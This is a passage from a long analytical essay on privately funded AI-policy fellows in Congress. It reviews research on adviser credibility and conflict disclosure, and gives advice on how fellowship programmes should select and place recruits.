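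These episodes also overlap. Cruz's letters relied on Politico's reporting, and the Examiner reused Stretton's quotation from two years earlier, so several stories may reflect one original investigation. Reporters choose cases that make good stories. Most Horizon fellows have never appeared in the news, and nobody has compared them with the ones who attracted criticism. Experiments on trust in advisers can test more directly whether people discount advice when they know of the adviser's commitment.

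### Effects on policy

RAND's drafts are the best evidence that people in this network shaped policy, but the effect did not last long. Trump revoked Biden's order within days of taking office in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. NIST officials may have kept some of what they learned from the companies' reports, but no one has measured this.

The effect of the Horizon fellows is harder to judge. To know whether a fellow changed the GAIN AI Act, one would need to compare early drafts, find out who suggested each change and estimate what Banks would have done without the fellow. The harm done by the publicity is also uncertain. Horizon kept growing despite the stories, but some offices may have quietly decided against hosting a fellow, and a fellow who worried about headlines might have avoided raising AI risk.

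The testing centre has clearly become weaker since Burns left. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared this would let politicians alter or suppress its findings, while others thought it might bring the centre more attention and money. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. If Burns had stayed, he might have kept the centre publishing, or the White House might have overruled him as well.

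## Does a known commitment make an adviser less credible?

Critics of the Horizon fellows assumed that advice is worth less once you know who pays the adviser. A congressional office might discount the advice for the same reason, or judge each memo on its merits. Experimenters have tested similar reactions among officials and the public by varying what they know about a source.

### The name on the report

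In *Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?*, Doberstein (2017) asked policy analysts in British Columbia's government to rate the credibility of research summaries on the minimum wage and on a tax rule that lets couples share income. The research came from universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. For half of the analysts, Doberstein randomly swapped the authors' names without changing the text.

The name on a paper strongly affected its credibility rating. Among the minimum-wage papers, analysts gave the lowest rating to one by the Fraser Institute, a right-leaning think tank. When the same text appeared under the names of University of Toronto academics, its odds of a higher rating rose by nearly 300%, according to Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?* The odds for a paper actually written by Toronto economists fell by 68% when it appeared under the name of a left-leaning think tank.

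Changes in odds sound bigger than changes in percentages, so here are two examples with invented starting points. If 40% of analysts had found the Fraser paper credible, quadrupling the odds would raise that to about 73%. If 80% had found the economists' paper credible, a 68% cut in the odds would lower that to 56%.

Academics were rated most credible overall, followed by think tanks and then advocacy groups. *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (Doberstein 2016) reports the same credibility bonus for academics and penalty for the others among 701 analysts in four provinces.

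The analysts may have had good reason for this. Some think tanks always seem to reach conclusions that suit their ideology, so a think tank's name is a clue to what its summary might leave out. But a chief of staff who reads a fellow's memo has probably worked with that fellow for months, so the sponsor's name should matter less by then. It probably matters most before the placement, when the office has little more than a CV.

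### Scientists who take a side

The public seems fairly accepting of scientists who recommend policies. In 2014 John Kotcher of George Mason University and his colleagues showed Americans a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* gives the sample as 1,235 people, recruited to represent the country. The post had six versions. In the mildest, Wilson reported a recent finding about carbon dioxide. In others he called for action in general, limits on emissions from coal plants or more nuclear power stations.

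Only the call for nuclear power hurt Wilson's credibility, according to one of the researchers in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, and Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* reported that the drop was slight. Conservatives found Wilson less credible than others did, whether or not he advocated anything. But this was a weak test of advocacy, because Wilson's post promoted an interview that participants never saw, and they rated every version of the post as more scientific than political.

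Members of the same team then tested other topics. In *Controversy matters* (2017), Beall, Myers and colleagues gave 2,453 Americans a newspaper article by Dr Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Some versions only described the danger. Others added a mild proposal or a controversial one. For flu, the mild proposal was a law requiring handwashing signs, and the controversial one was a law requiring everyone to get a yearly flu shot. The table shows how Wilson's credibility, rated from 1 to 8, changed compared with the version that only described the danger. The average rating was about 5.8.

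| Subject | Mild proposal | Controversial proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 (could be chance) | −0.38 |
| Marijuana | −0.05 (could be chance) | +0.17 (could be chance) |
| Severe weather | +0.28 | +0.26 |
| Climate change | +0.29 | +0.01 (could be chance) |

Advocacy raised Wilson's credibility in three cases and lowered it in one. A programming error put eight answer buttons under seven labels, but this affected every group alike and probably didn't distort the comparisons much.

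Open support for a politician had a far larger effect. In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, surveyed 4,260 Americans the following summer. A randomly chosen half read a summary of the endorsement, and the rest read about the journal's new page design.

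The endorsement lowered Trump supporters' trust in *Nature*, by 0.85 standard deviations on whether it was well informed and by 0.63 on whether it was unbiased. When Zhang offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new Covid variants, about 23% of the Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement asked for one from *Nature*, compared with 37% of those who hadn't. The endorsement also slightly lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, and there was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of either candidate.

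Trump supporters who hadn't expected *Nature* to endorse a candidate lost two to three times as much trust in it as those who felt sure it had endorsed one. But people who already believed that *Nature* took sides probably trusted it less before the survey began. So although the result could suggest that surprise does the damage and openness would help, an adviser who declares a commitment early may lose the same amount of trust, just less suddenly.

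### Why the results differ

Zhang explains the contrast with Kotcher's result using a scale proposed by the climate scientist Simon Donner. Describing evidence is at one end, recommending a policy is further along, and urging a political tactic, such as voting for someone, is near the other end, where Donner expected the greatest risk to credibility. On this scale, a fellow who tells a senator that AI might escape human control is close to Kotcher's Dr Wilson, while one whom the office connects with the other party's donors is closer to *Nature*.

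That distinction may not last. Liberals are now much more likely than conservatives to worry that AI could end humanity, so Republican offices may come to see that worry as a sign of party loyalty. Ruth, the procurement lawyer who fears catastrophe, could then lose credibility with Republicans in Congress for an opinion they would only have found odd in 2023.

Apparent motives also matter. Beall and colleagues found that the proposals affected Wilson's credibility partly by changing people's views of why he had written the article, especially whether he wanted to serve the public or to persuade it. Older research they review suggests that people distrust advisers who stand to gain from their advice and give more credit to those who argue against their own interests. A former OpenAI employee who recommends licences for AI developers will therefore face a suspicion that Ruth would not, even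 if both wrote the same memo. A machine-learning researcher who took a large pay cut to work in Congress might get the benefit of the doubt, but she could lose it if the office learned that she still owned shares in her old company.

### Does it help to state one's values?

*Values in environmental research* (Elliott, McCright and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people trust scientists more for being open about their values. Participants saw a slide by a fictional scientist on the safety of BPA, a chemical used in plastics. Some versions of the slide also stated the scientist's preference for promoting economic growth or protecting public health.

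Among 494 people who read Spence's assessment of the science, trust in him was 0.89 points lower on a seven-point scale when he said he favoured growth than when he stated no values, and 0.46 points lower when he said he favoured health. Another 482 people read a policy recommendation instead. Their trust was 1.05 points lower when he favoured growth, while the effect of favouring health could have been due to chance. No group trusted Spence more when he stated his values, even if they shared them.

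He often remained credible when his conclusion went against his declared values. If that holds for AI advice, Ruth would be most believable when she tells a senator that a testing rule isn't worth its cost. Helen, the export-control specialist who dismisses talk of extinction, would be most believable when she says that one is needed. Similarly, in Crawford and Sobel's model of biased advice, a senator learns most from a strict adviser when that adviser recommends a light rule.

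The penalty for stating values may not be real. In *Values disclosures and trust in science*, Hicks and Lobato (2022) repeated the original experiment and found no evidence that stating values lowered trust, or that it mattered whether participants shared those values. The original finding was already tentative because its samples were recruited online and became small once split into groups. Together, the two studies give an adviser little reason to expect that disclosing values will increase trust, and only weak reason to fear that it will reduce it.

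None of these experiments involved AI. The closest study that did is *Value-Based Narratives Foster Trust in Scientists and Communication Behaviors*, in which American adults read a medical scientist's account of the values that had led the scientist to develop AI for diagnosis. Readers who saw the scientist as benevolent identified more with the scientist, and those who identified more were more inclined to accept the story's message. The researchers advise scientists to talk about their altruistic motives instead of their credentials. But a scientist who builds a medical tool is in a very different position from a Senate aide who fears extinction. Nobody seems to have given congressional staff the same AI memo attributed to a worried author and to an unworried one.

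How an adviser states a fear could affect their credibility as much as the fear itself. Koetke (2024) found that people trusted scientists more, and were more willing to believe their research, when the scientists were described as intellectually humble. Ruth might be trusted more if she put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and said which test results would lower that estimate than if she announced that disaster is coming.

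### Should advisers say what they fear?

In 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, co-founders of the AI safety company Conjecture, published the essay "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy". They complained that many people who privately wanted to halt the race to build very powerful AI were publicly supporting much milder policies. These people considered this strategy, but Leahy and Alfour called it lying. They argued that it makes coordination harder, because the few who state the danger plainly look like extremists when better-known colleagues sound calm, and that politicians cannot respond to a fear nobody tells them about.

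The opposing view is that a staff member works for the host. A senator who asks Tom, the philosophy graduate, to compare two procurement clauses wants to know which clause is better. An aide who raised his own views on extinction in every memo would be using the senator's time for his own cause, and would soon stop getting assignments. Offices also don't expect staff with strong private beliefs about abortion or war to declare them before working on a highways bill.

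Distinguishing between silence, selective emphasis and deception resolves much of the disagreement. Suppose Ruth works for a senator who cares about fraud, and she recommends a testing rule for AI systems the government buys.

- If Ruth never mentions her views on extinction because they don't affect the recommendation, she is silent, and the senator loses nothing.
- If she writes only about fraud, although her main reason is fear of losing control over AI, she is being selective. Everything in the memo may be true. But the senator might drop the rule if a cheaper way to stop fraud came along, and wouldn't know that Ruth had another reason for wanting it.
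- If the senator asks whether she has other reasons and she says no, she is deceiving her employer.

Leahy and Alfour's charge of lying fits the last case and arguably some versions of the second. It doesn't fit someone who thinks a halt is impossible, supports a testing law as the best available option and says so when asked. Their essay was mainly about people and organisations speaking publicly in their own names, who have a stronger duty to volunteer their views than someone working in an office where another person makes the decisions.

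The second case is the hardest, because political staff routinely choose the arguments that will persuade their boss. A reasonable test is whether knowing what Ruth left out would change how the senator reads the memo. If it would, the senator needs to know. In Che and Kartik's model of advisers who can withhold evidence, the decision maker can allow for an adviser's slant only because she knows what the adviser believes.

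An adviser can be open with officials but secretive towards the public. *Politico* found that Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, had circulated a proposal for licensing AI and asked recipients to keep the document and its attribution "off the public internet". According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Alstott said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. RAND said the document was not final. The staff presumably knew whose proposal they were reading, so Alstott was not deceiving them, but outsiders had no chance to object.

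### When disclosure makes advice worse

Even an honest declaration can backfire, as Cain, Loewenstein and Moore showed in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They had 147 students act as advisers or estimators and judge the value of coins in jars. The advisers examined each jar closely and suggested a value. The estimators read an adviser's suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and then guessed its value. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high.

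The six jars held $18.16 on average. Cain gives the average advice in each group:

| Adviser's incentive | Did the estimator know? | Average advice |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guess | Yes | $16.48 |
| High guess | No | $20.16 |
| High guess | Yes | $24.16 |

Compared with advisers who had no conflict, those with a hidden conflict suggested $3.68 more and those with a disclosed conflict $7.68 more. Estimators who knew about the conflict didn't discount the advice enough to make up for the extra exaggeration. Disclosure therefore left them with less money and their advisers with more.

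*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) offers two explanations for why disclosure can make advice more biased. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may exaggerate to compensate. Disclosure can also ease the adviser's conscience, since the listener has been warned. In a later experiment, people judged misleading advice less unethical when a disclosure came first. A fellow who has told the office "you know I'm worried about AI" might likewise feel free to leave out opposing evidence.

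Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives the advice. In another of their experiments, advisers recommended one of two dice rolls for prizes, and some advisers earned a prize only if the other person picked the worse roll. Among people whose adviser recommended the worse roll, 52% took it when they didn't know about the conflict, and 81% took it when the adviser had disclosed it. People told of the conflict trusted the advice less, but felt awkward about refusing it because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. Something similar could happen with other commitments, since *Insinuation Anxiety*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, found that disclosing a conflict can have a perverse effect on the relationship whether or not the conflict is financial.

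A Senate office differs from these experiments in ways that should make disclosure work better. The coin-jar advisers were anonymous and faced no penalty for misleading anyone, while a fellow who exaggerates may find that staff stop reading their memos. Loewenstein and colleagues cite research suggesting that disclosure works better when people can punish biased advisers or get many rounds of feedback. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, also list several studies in which disclosure improved the advice. But the office will get feedback on a forecast about AI in 2035 too late to learn from it.

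In the dice experiments, people were much less likely to follow bad advice when they learned of the conflict privately from an outside source rather than from the adviser. They also resisted it better when they had time to think or could decide without the adviser present. A second adviser with no conflict can help, but Loewenstein and colleagues found that both advisers had to give their views at the same time, with each one's position clearly labelled. An office would do better to learn about a fellow's funding from the sponsor's paperwork before the placement, and to ask someone like Helen for a second opinion on Ruth's memo, than to rely on Ruth to disclose her bias each time.

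### What privately paid fellows must disclose

The House and Senate have their own rules for fellows in their offices, although *Politico* said the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets nonprofits pay fellows on Capitol Hill as well as in federal agencies. The House mainly restricts what fellows may work on, and it had no disclosure records for POGO to examine in 2016.

The Senate requires more paperwork. Under its Rule 41, if someone outside the government pays a person to work in a Senate office for more than four weeks, that person's supervisor must tell the Senate Ethics Committee who is paying and how much, at the start and again each quarter. Anyone who works full-time for more than 90 days in a year must also agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. The code bars staff from using their position to advance a bill whose main purpose is to enrich themselves or a small group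 to which they belong.

A fellow on detail to an executive agency may have to file a financial disclosure report, depending on the job, but the public usually can't see it. Under federal ethics regulations, employees should also stay out of certain matters if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality. This applies to specific matters, such as a grant or contract, in which a current employer or one from the past year is a party. A fellow paid by Horizon should not help decide whether Horizon gets a grant. A general rule on AI testing has no particular parties, so the same fellow could normally work on it.

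These rules cover money and employers, and none requires a fellow to declare a belief. The federal regulations even specify that employees need not withdraw from a matter because of their political, religious or moral views. David Skaggs, the former congressman who criticised Horizon in 2023, wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". He could learn from the Senate's forms who pays a fellow, if supervisors filed them, but he couldn't use them to distinguish Ruth from Helen.

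A rule requiring fellows to declare their views would be hard to write and open to abuse. Officials could use the answers to blacklist people, and applicants would learn which answers were safe. It makes more sense for the office to ask fellows directly about anything that bears on the work, and for them to answer truthfully.

### The Federalist Society

American conservatives built a network much more open about its purpose. Law students founded the Federalist Society in 1982 because they thought liberal ideas dominated the law schools. The society describes itself as a group of conservatives and libertarians, takes no official position on particular policies and invites liberals to debate at its events. Its members who become judges tend to have excellent conventional credentials, including degrees from leading law schools and clerkships with senior judges.

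The network gained a great deal from this combination. During the 2016 campaign, Donald Trump promised judges "all picked by the Federalist Society". Leonard Leo, then a senior officer of the society, helped draw up the lists from which Trump chose Neil Gorsuch, Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett for the Supreme Court. The American Bar Association rated all three "well qualified". In 2022 all three voted to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the abortion-rights ruling that many conservative lawyers had opposed for decades.

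The loss of perceived impartiality is harder to measure. In January 2020 the federal judiciary's ethics committee circulated draft advice that judges should not belong to the Federalist Society or its liberal counterpart, the American Constitution Society, because membership could make the public doubt their neutrality. More than 200 judges objected, and the committee dropped the proposal that July. Senate votes also suggest a loss of trust across parties, though general polarisation probably explains much of the change. Antonin Scalia, who had advised the Federalist Society's first students in Chicago, was confirmed 98 to 0 in 1986, while Barrett got no Democratic votes in 2020. But Ketanji Brown Jackson, a Democratic nominee with no link to the Federalist Society, got only three Republican votes in 2022.

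The Federalist Society's openness didn't guarantee Trump's loyalty either. In May 2025, after a trade court ruled against his tariffs, he complained that the society had given him bad advice about judges.

One defender of Horizon doubted that an openly risk-focused institute could place fellows as successfully. The Federalist Society shows that a network with declared views can place people in very powerful jobs, provided that whoever makes the appointments wants those views. The Society also didn't need the other party's trust, because a president and a friendly Senate majority can appoint a judge for life. A fellow, by contrast, serves for a year, has no vote and works for someone who may lose the next election. Horizon's fellows have worked for both parties, and a sponsor that declared a cause would probably lose some of those placements. Such a sponsor would also have had little to offer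 an administration that was using "effective altruism" as an insult in September 2026.

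## How should a programme choose for a particular post?

A programme that accepts only applicants who are worried about catastrophic risk has fewer people to choose from, so it will usually get less able fellows. How much less able they are depends on how many applicants share the worry and how well the programme's tests identify ability.

### The cost of a smaller pool

Suppose a programme has 20 places and 500 applicants, 50 of whom hold the shared risk view. Suppose also that ability follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) and is unrelated to the view. If the programme takes the most able fraction *p* of a pool, the average ability of those chosen, in standard deviations above the average applicant, is the height of the curve at the cut-off divided by *p*.

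Choosing 20 people from all 500 means taking the top 4%. The cut-off is 1.75 standard deviations above average, where the curve's height is 0.086, so the fellows' average ability is 0.086 ÷ 0.04, or about 2.15 standard deviations above average. Choosing 20 from the 50 worried applicants means taking the top 40%. The cut-off falls to 0.25, where the curve's height is 0.386, so the fellows' average ability is 0.386 ÷ 0.4, or about 0.97.

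These figures assume a perfect test of ability. If the programme's test correlates 0.5 with ability, both averages halve, to 1.08 and 0.48, leaving a gap of about 0.6. That gap would lower the typical fellow from about the 86th percentile of applicants to the 69th.

A correlation of 0.5 is slightly optimistic. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lowered many earlier estimates of how well hiring tests predict job performance. Structured interviews, where every candidate gets the same questions, predicted it best, at 0.42. Tests of job knowledge scored 0.40, work samples 0.33, unstructured interviews 0.19 and years of experience 0.07. The average across combinations of up to five measures was 0.47. A programme that relied on unstructured interviews would lose only 0.23 by narrowing its pool, because it would choose badly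 from both the wide pool and the narrow one.

The invented programme is about the size of TechCongress, which placed 14 fellows in 2025 and aimed for 20 in 2026. The American Association for the Advancement of Science is even more selective, choosing six AI fellows from more than 230 candidates, according to Wood (2025).

Restricting the pool to worried applicants makes up for the loss in ability only if a worried fellow is worth more than an equally able unworried one. Open selection would bring in about two of the 50 worried applicants anyway, so the restriction adds about 18 worried fellows. Spread over those 18, the loss is about 0.66 standard deviations of ability each. A sponsor should therefore restrict the pool only if it would rather have a worried fellow than an unworried one who is about 0.66 standard deviations more able.

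| Worried applicants out of 500 | Fellows' average ability if only worried applicants are eligible | Loss compared with open selection | What each extra worried fellow must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 250 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Fear of AI has spread so widely that some programmes may now be closer to the bottom row than the top.

Research on how well employees' values match their employer's gives a rough estimate of the benefit. *The Use of Person–Organization Fit in Employment Decision Making*, a meta-analysis by Arthur, Bell and colleagues, found that this match had a correlation of 0.15 with job performance and 0.24 with turnover. If the 50 worried applicants were the best-matched tenth of the pool, a correlation of 0.15 would make them about 0.29 standard deviations better at the job than everyone else, less than half of the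 0.66 needed. Even that estimate is probably too high, because a fellow's values have to match the host's, not the sponsor's.

A sponsor may also value fellows who share its views because it cannot monitor how they use their discretion. Nobody has measured that benefit, and it must vary a good deal from post to post.

### Asking applicants what they believe

So far we have assumed that the programme knows applicants' views on catastrophic risk. In practice it would have to ask, and applicants can usually guess the answer the funder hopes for.

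Suppose a fifth of the 500 applicants hold the view. When the programme asks, 90% of those who hold it say so, and 40% of the others claim to hold it too. Of the 250 applicants who profess the view, only 90, or 36%, hold it.

If the programme chose its 20 fellows from these 250 people, about seven would hold the view, compared with four under open selection. The fellows' average ability would be 0.15 standard deviations lower, a total loss across the 20 fellows of about 0.93 standard deviations for each additional believer. With a perfect test of belief, the loss for each additional believer would be 0.47.

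Some of the 160 might have exaggerated a mild worry rather than lied. Even so, the programme would be keeping 160 people who claimed to share the view and turning away 240 who honestly said they didn't, though a senator would rather have an adviser from the honest group.

### Better questions

In the online discussion *Horizon Institute for Public Service is not x-risk-pilled*, one participant thought people relied too much on whether someone seemed worried, and proposed several more revealing questions. One was to imagine how the candidate would answer a senator who asked what the senator needs to know about AI. Tom, the philosophy graduate who fears catastrophe, might talk about loss of control for ten minutes without mentioning a bill.

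The participant would also want to know whether the candidate could discuss a serious text in depth with a congressional aide for at least 15 minutes. The examples included a talk by Yoshua Bengio and AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Ben, the economics graduate with no settled opinion, could claim to fear extinction but would soon run out of things to say about it.

Finally, the senator lets the candidate work on anything in the office's technology portfolio. Helen, the export-control specialist, would probably choose chip smuggling as her subject. A sponsor would learn more about what she'd do in the post from that choice than from her views on extinction risk.

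The same participant thought "what are your biggest priorities?" was a good question if it covered every topic in AI policy. They thought it was a bad idea to ask whether existential risk from advanced AI is important, especially as the only question, because anyone can say yes without giving it any priority. When someone objected that funders had had bad experiences with people who only claimed to care about safety, the participant replied that questions like the first would have caught more of them.

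References have a similar weakness. The participant often heard people call someone "amazing", but when the participant asked what that person believed or had worked on, they had no idea. A programme could ask each referee to describe one piece of the applicant's work and what was wrong with it.

Nobody has tested whether these questions predict how well a fellow does. They resemble the methods Sackett and colleagues found most accurate, which sample the job itself. But a friendly chat about AI 2027 is still an unstructured interview, so every candidate needs the same text and the same scoring. *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (2026) cites research suggesting that interviewers choose more consistently when they split a judgement into parts, agree on standards in advance and combine independent ratings. For the senator question, one interviewer could score the answer's accuracy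 and another whether a busy non-specialist would understand it, before either hears the other's opinion.

Several short tasks are also better than one long one. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), educational testing has shown that performance on one task only weakly predicts performance on the next. Medical schools therefore move candidates through a series of stations, and some use trained people who portray the same patient to everyone. A fellowship could hire a former congressional aide to play the same impatient chief of staff for every applicant. A live exercise is also harder to hand off to an AI model than a memo written at home.

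Graders should not know whose work they are reading. Officials in British Columbia gave identical research very different ratings depending on the name attached to it. An interviewer who shares Tom's fears could easily overrate his memo.

### Matching the person to the post

The ratings in this table are judgements based on how much freedom the post gives, who can check the work, and what harm a bad appointment could do.

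| Post | Discretion | Ease of monitoring | Need for impartiality | Harm from a wrong choice | What should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member's personal office | Moderate | Easy, except on technical points | Moderate | Limited | Whatever expertise the office lacks |
| Committee | High | Moderate | High | Large | Expertise; no wish to sabotage the work |
| Testing body | High on technical choices | Hard, unless others repeat the tests | Very high | Very large | Technical skill and knowledge of how AI could become dangerous |
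| Think tank | High | Easy, because the work is public | Moderate | Limited | Choice of subject and quality of research |
| Campaign group | Moderate | Easy | Low | Moderate | Shared risk view and good judgement in public |
| Manager of the recruiting programme | Very high | Hard | High towards applicants | Large, and repeated every year | Commitment to the programme's purpose and skill at judging people |

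### Congressional offices

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, advertised in October 2026 for a fellow who would work only on AI. The post is paid and supports his work on emerging technology and national security, according to the news release reproduced by Targeted News Service. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign...*, found no other House member who had directly recruited personal staff for AI alone. Other offices assign AI to someone who also covers several other subjects.

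Moran wants someone with expertise in AI, policy research or national security. He already takes the dangers of AI seriously. He introduced a bill that would make leading AI companies report dangerous capabilities and security breaches, and co-sponsored another that would make them keep the ability to shut down their models. He also co-sponsors three export-control bills and sits on the House's China committee.

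Helen would suit this office well. Moran doesn't need persuading that AI could be dangerous, and Helen knows much more than Tom about three of Moran's bills. If she doubted the case for a shutdown requirement, Moran would hear the objections before his opponents raised them. Ruth, the procurement lawyer who fears catastrophe, might be more useful to a member who had never thought about losing control over AI.

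A personal office reads its fellow's memos and can see whether they help, so a poor choice of fellow does limited damage. It is harder for the office to check the memos' technical claims. Irwin explains that technical knowledge usually reaches members through committee staff, whose briefings the personal staff then adapt to the member's priorities. Moran isn't on the committees most relevant to major AI bills, so he would depend on his fellow more than a member who gets those briefings.

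Committee staff have more power. *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About* (Lenhart, 2026) describes the House antitrust investigation of Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook, in which a subcommittee received almost 1.3 million documents and interviewed more than 240 people over 16 months. Staff who choose which documents to read closely can change what the investigation finds, and few colleagues have time to retrace their work. The number of House committee staff fell from 2,233 in 1992 to 1,170 in 2023.

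In 1946 Congress told committees to hire professional staff "without regard to political affiliations and solely on the basis of fitness". In 1970 it reserved some posts for the minority party. The majority now hires most committee staff, and Democrats expect to control the House from January 2027. A sponsor therefore needs candidates whom Democratic committee chairs will trust, and some for the Republican minority.

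A sponsor filling a committee post should prefer Helen or Ruth to Tom, who couldn't yet draft the text. It should still turn down an expert who hopes the law will fail. The experiment with students stuffing campaign letters suggests that excluding opponents avoids most of the loss of effort, and a committee post gives an opponent many chances to do harm.

### Testing bodies

In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill to put the government's AI testing centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The centre's staff make technical choices that few outsiders can judge, such as when to stop looking for a problem.

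Suppose an AI model does something dangerous in 1% of attempts. The chance that a tester never sees it is about 61% after 50 attempts (0.99 to the power of 50) and about 5% after 300. A tester who thinks the danger is far-fetched may stop early, and one who is sure it exists may keep changing the test until something goes wrong.

A tester therefore needs to understand how AI might become dangerous, whether or not they expect it to. The 15-minute discussion of a serious text would show whether a candidate does. To limit the effect of testers' expectations, the centre could fix the number of attempts before it sees any results and have a second person repeat the important tests. Companies and officials of both parties also have to accept the findings, and they may not if the chief tester is well known for predicting catastrophe.

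Skill matters most for a post at the testing centre. Representative Jay Obernolte, who wrote the centre's bill, has also backed the AI Talent Act, which he said would help agencies recruit people with "real, demonstrated skills" (Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2025). A sponsor should also ask candidates about their past employers and any shares they own. Collin Burns lasted four days at the centre, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic.

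### Think tanks, campaigns and the programme's own staff

A think tank can have a point of view if it is open about it. The R Street Institute offers congressional staff a six-week course on AI policy through a "market-oriented lens", according to its *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*. Staff who sign up know roughly what to expect and can ask someone else for the other side.

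Think tank fellows often choose their own subjects, so the main danger for a sponsor worried about catastrophic risk is that they will work on something unrelated. The sponsor can avoid this by choosing fellows based on their proposed projects, as the Federation of American Scientists does. Helen might write an excellent paper on how to track AI chips, and it could later help to enforce an agreement on dangerous AI. If she got something wrong, critics could point it out in public.

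Campaign groups have the best reason to require recruits to share their view of catastrophic risk. Gabriel Alfour devised a plan for one such group, ControlAI, to address the risk of extinction from superintelligence. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) argues that most policymakers have never heard of extinction risk, and that AI policy organisations care too much about respectability because they assume the hard part is persuasion. Someone who privately thought the danger was nonsense couldn't honestly campaign on it. But belief alone isn't enough, as the Center for AI Safety found with John Sherman.

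A fellowship's manager sets the criteria and trains the interviewers, so they need to be committed to the programme's purpose, or it may drift. The purpose may be something other than reducing catastrophic risk. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely could run Horizon well if the aim is to bring technical experts into government, but would be a strange choice to run a programme for a donor who wanted to prevent extinction. Any manager has to be able to recognise a good candidate who disagrees with them, and giving the final decision to two people with different views would help.

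### Mixing a cohort

A sponsor that wants some worried fellows can reserve only some of the places for them. In the first example, with 50 worried applicants and a test that correlates 0.5 with ability, reserving five of the 20 places would lower the cohort's average ability by only about 0.02 standard deviations. Reserving ten would lower it by 0.13, and reserving all 20 would lower it by 0.59. The loss is small at first because the best worried applicants are nearly as good as the people they replace, and it grows as places go to applicants whom the programme would never otherwise have considered.

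Formal quotas for belief would again give applicants a reason to claim a view just to get in. A programme could get much of the benefit by advertising widely and choosing a cohort whose members gave different answers to the free-choice question. *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021) suggests that plenty of people would apply. One fellowship programme received 865 applications from technologists in a year, some from people willing to take six-figure pay cuts. The testimony attributes the shortage of technologists in Congress to the narrow routes into its jobs.

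A programme can also balance where fellows go. TechCongress places equal numbers with Democratic and Republican offices. Outsiders can verify this much more easily than a balance of beliefs.

Pairing a fellow who worries about catastrophic risk with a sceptic could help both catch mistakes. But a fellow in a senator's office can't show a confidential memo to a partner who works for somebody else, least of all for the other party. The exchange would work better during training, when both could write advice on the same published bill and then mark each other's drafts. Think tanks can continue the exchange afterwards.

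### A permanent office in Congress

Congress would depend less on privately chosen fellows if it employed more experts itself. In October 2026, four Democrats and a Republican in the House introduced a bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology to succeed the Office of Technology Assessment, which closed in 1995. One of them, Sean Casten, said he was confident in judging energy technologies but not cybersecurity or gene drives, according to Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026).

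The proposed technology office would have to answer questions from Congress within two weeks. Will (2026) reports in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* that its staff might include scientists and engineers on leave from universities, companies or research groups for up to a year. Congress already gets some technical advice from its research service and its audit office, but Takano (2024) says a 2019 review found gaps in that advice, including in short- and medium-term reports and early warnings.

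A member could use the new office to check a fellow's claims. If Tom said that a testing rule was cheap, or Helen said it was unworkable, the member could get a second opinion in a fortnight from someone neither fellow's sponsor had chosen. A fellow's bias would do less harm, so a sponsor would have less reason to worry about a fellow's beliefs in either direction. The office wouldn't replace fellows, because a nonpartisan expert can't negotiate an amendment on a member's behalf.

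If an AI company kept paying an engineer on leave during a year at the office, members would have the same reason to be suspicious that Horizon's critics had. People who stay only a year also take what they have learned with them when they go.

The office may never open, since earlier bills to revive it failed and the sponsors of this one had about two months to pass it before the session ended. The bill also specifies no funding. Takano, Beyer and colleagues (2025) had asked for $6 million to begin rebuilding the old office, after an earlier attempt passed a committee by voice vote but was left out of the final spending law. The same sum would pay about 40 of Horizon's standard fellows for a year.

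### What a programme should measure

Decades of research on other jobs support the advice on interviewing. The advice on which recruit suits which post is mostly judgement, supported in places by theory and by experiments on people who weren't policy fellows. A programme could test much of this advice with information it already collects or could easily get.

The programme should keep each applicant's scores for separate tasks, and later compare fellows' scores with their hosts' ratings and with grades given to their memos by readers who don't know who wrote them. It should ask fellows the free-choice question again when they leave, to see whether their priorities have changed. It should ask hosts why they turned candidates down, and record what former fellows work on as well as whether they are still in government. Where possible, it should also follow applicants who narrowly missed a place,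 because their careers show what fellows might have done without the programme.

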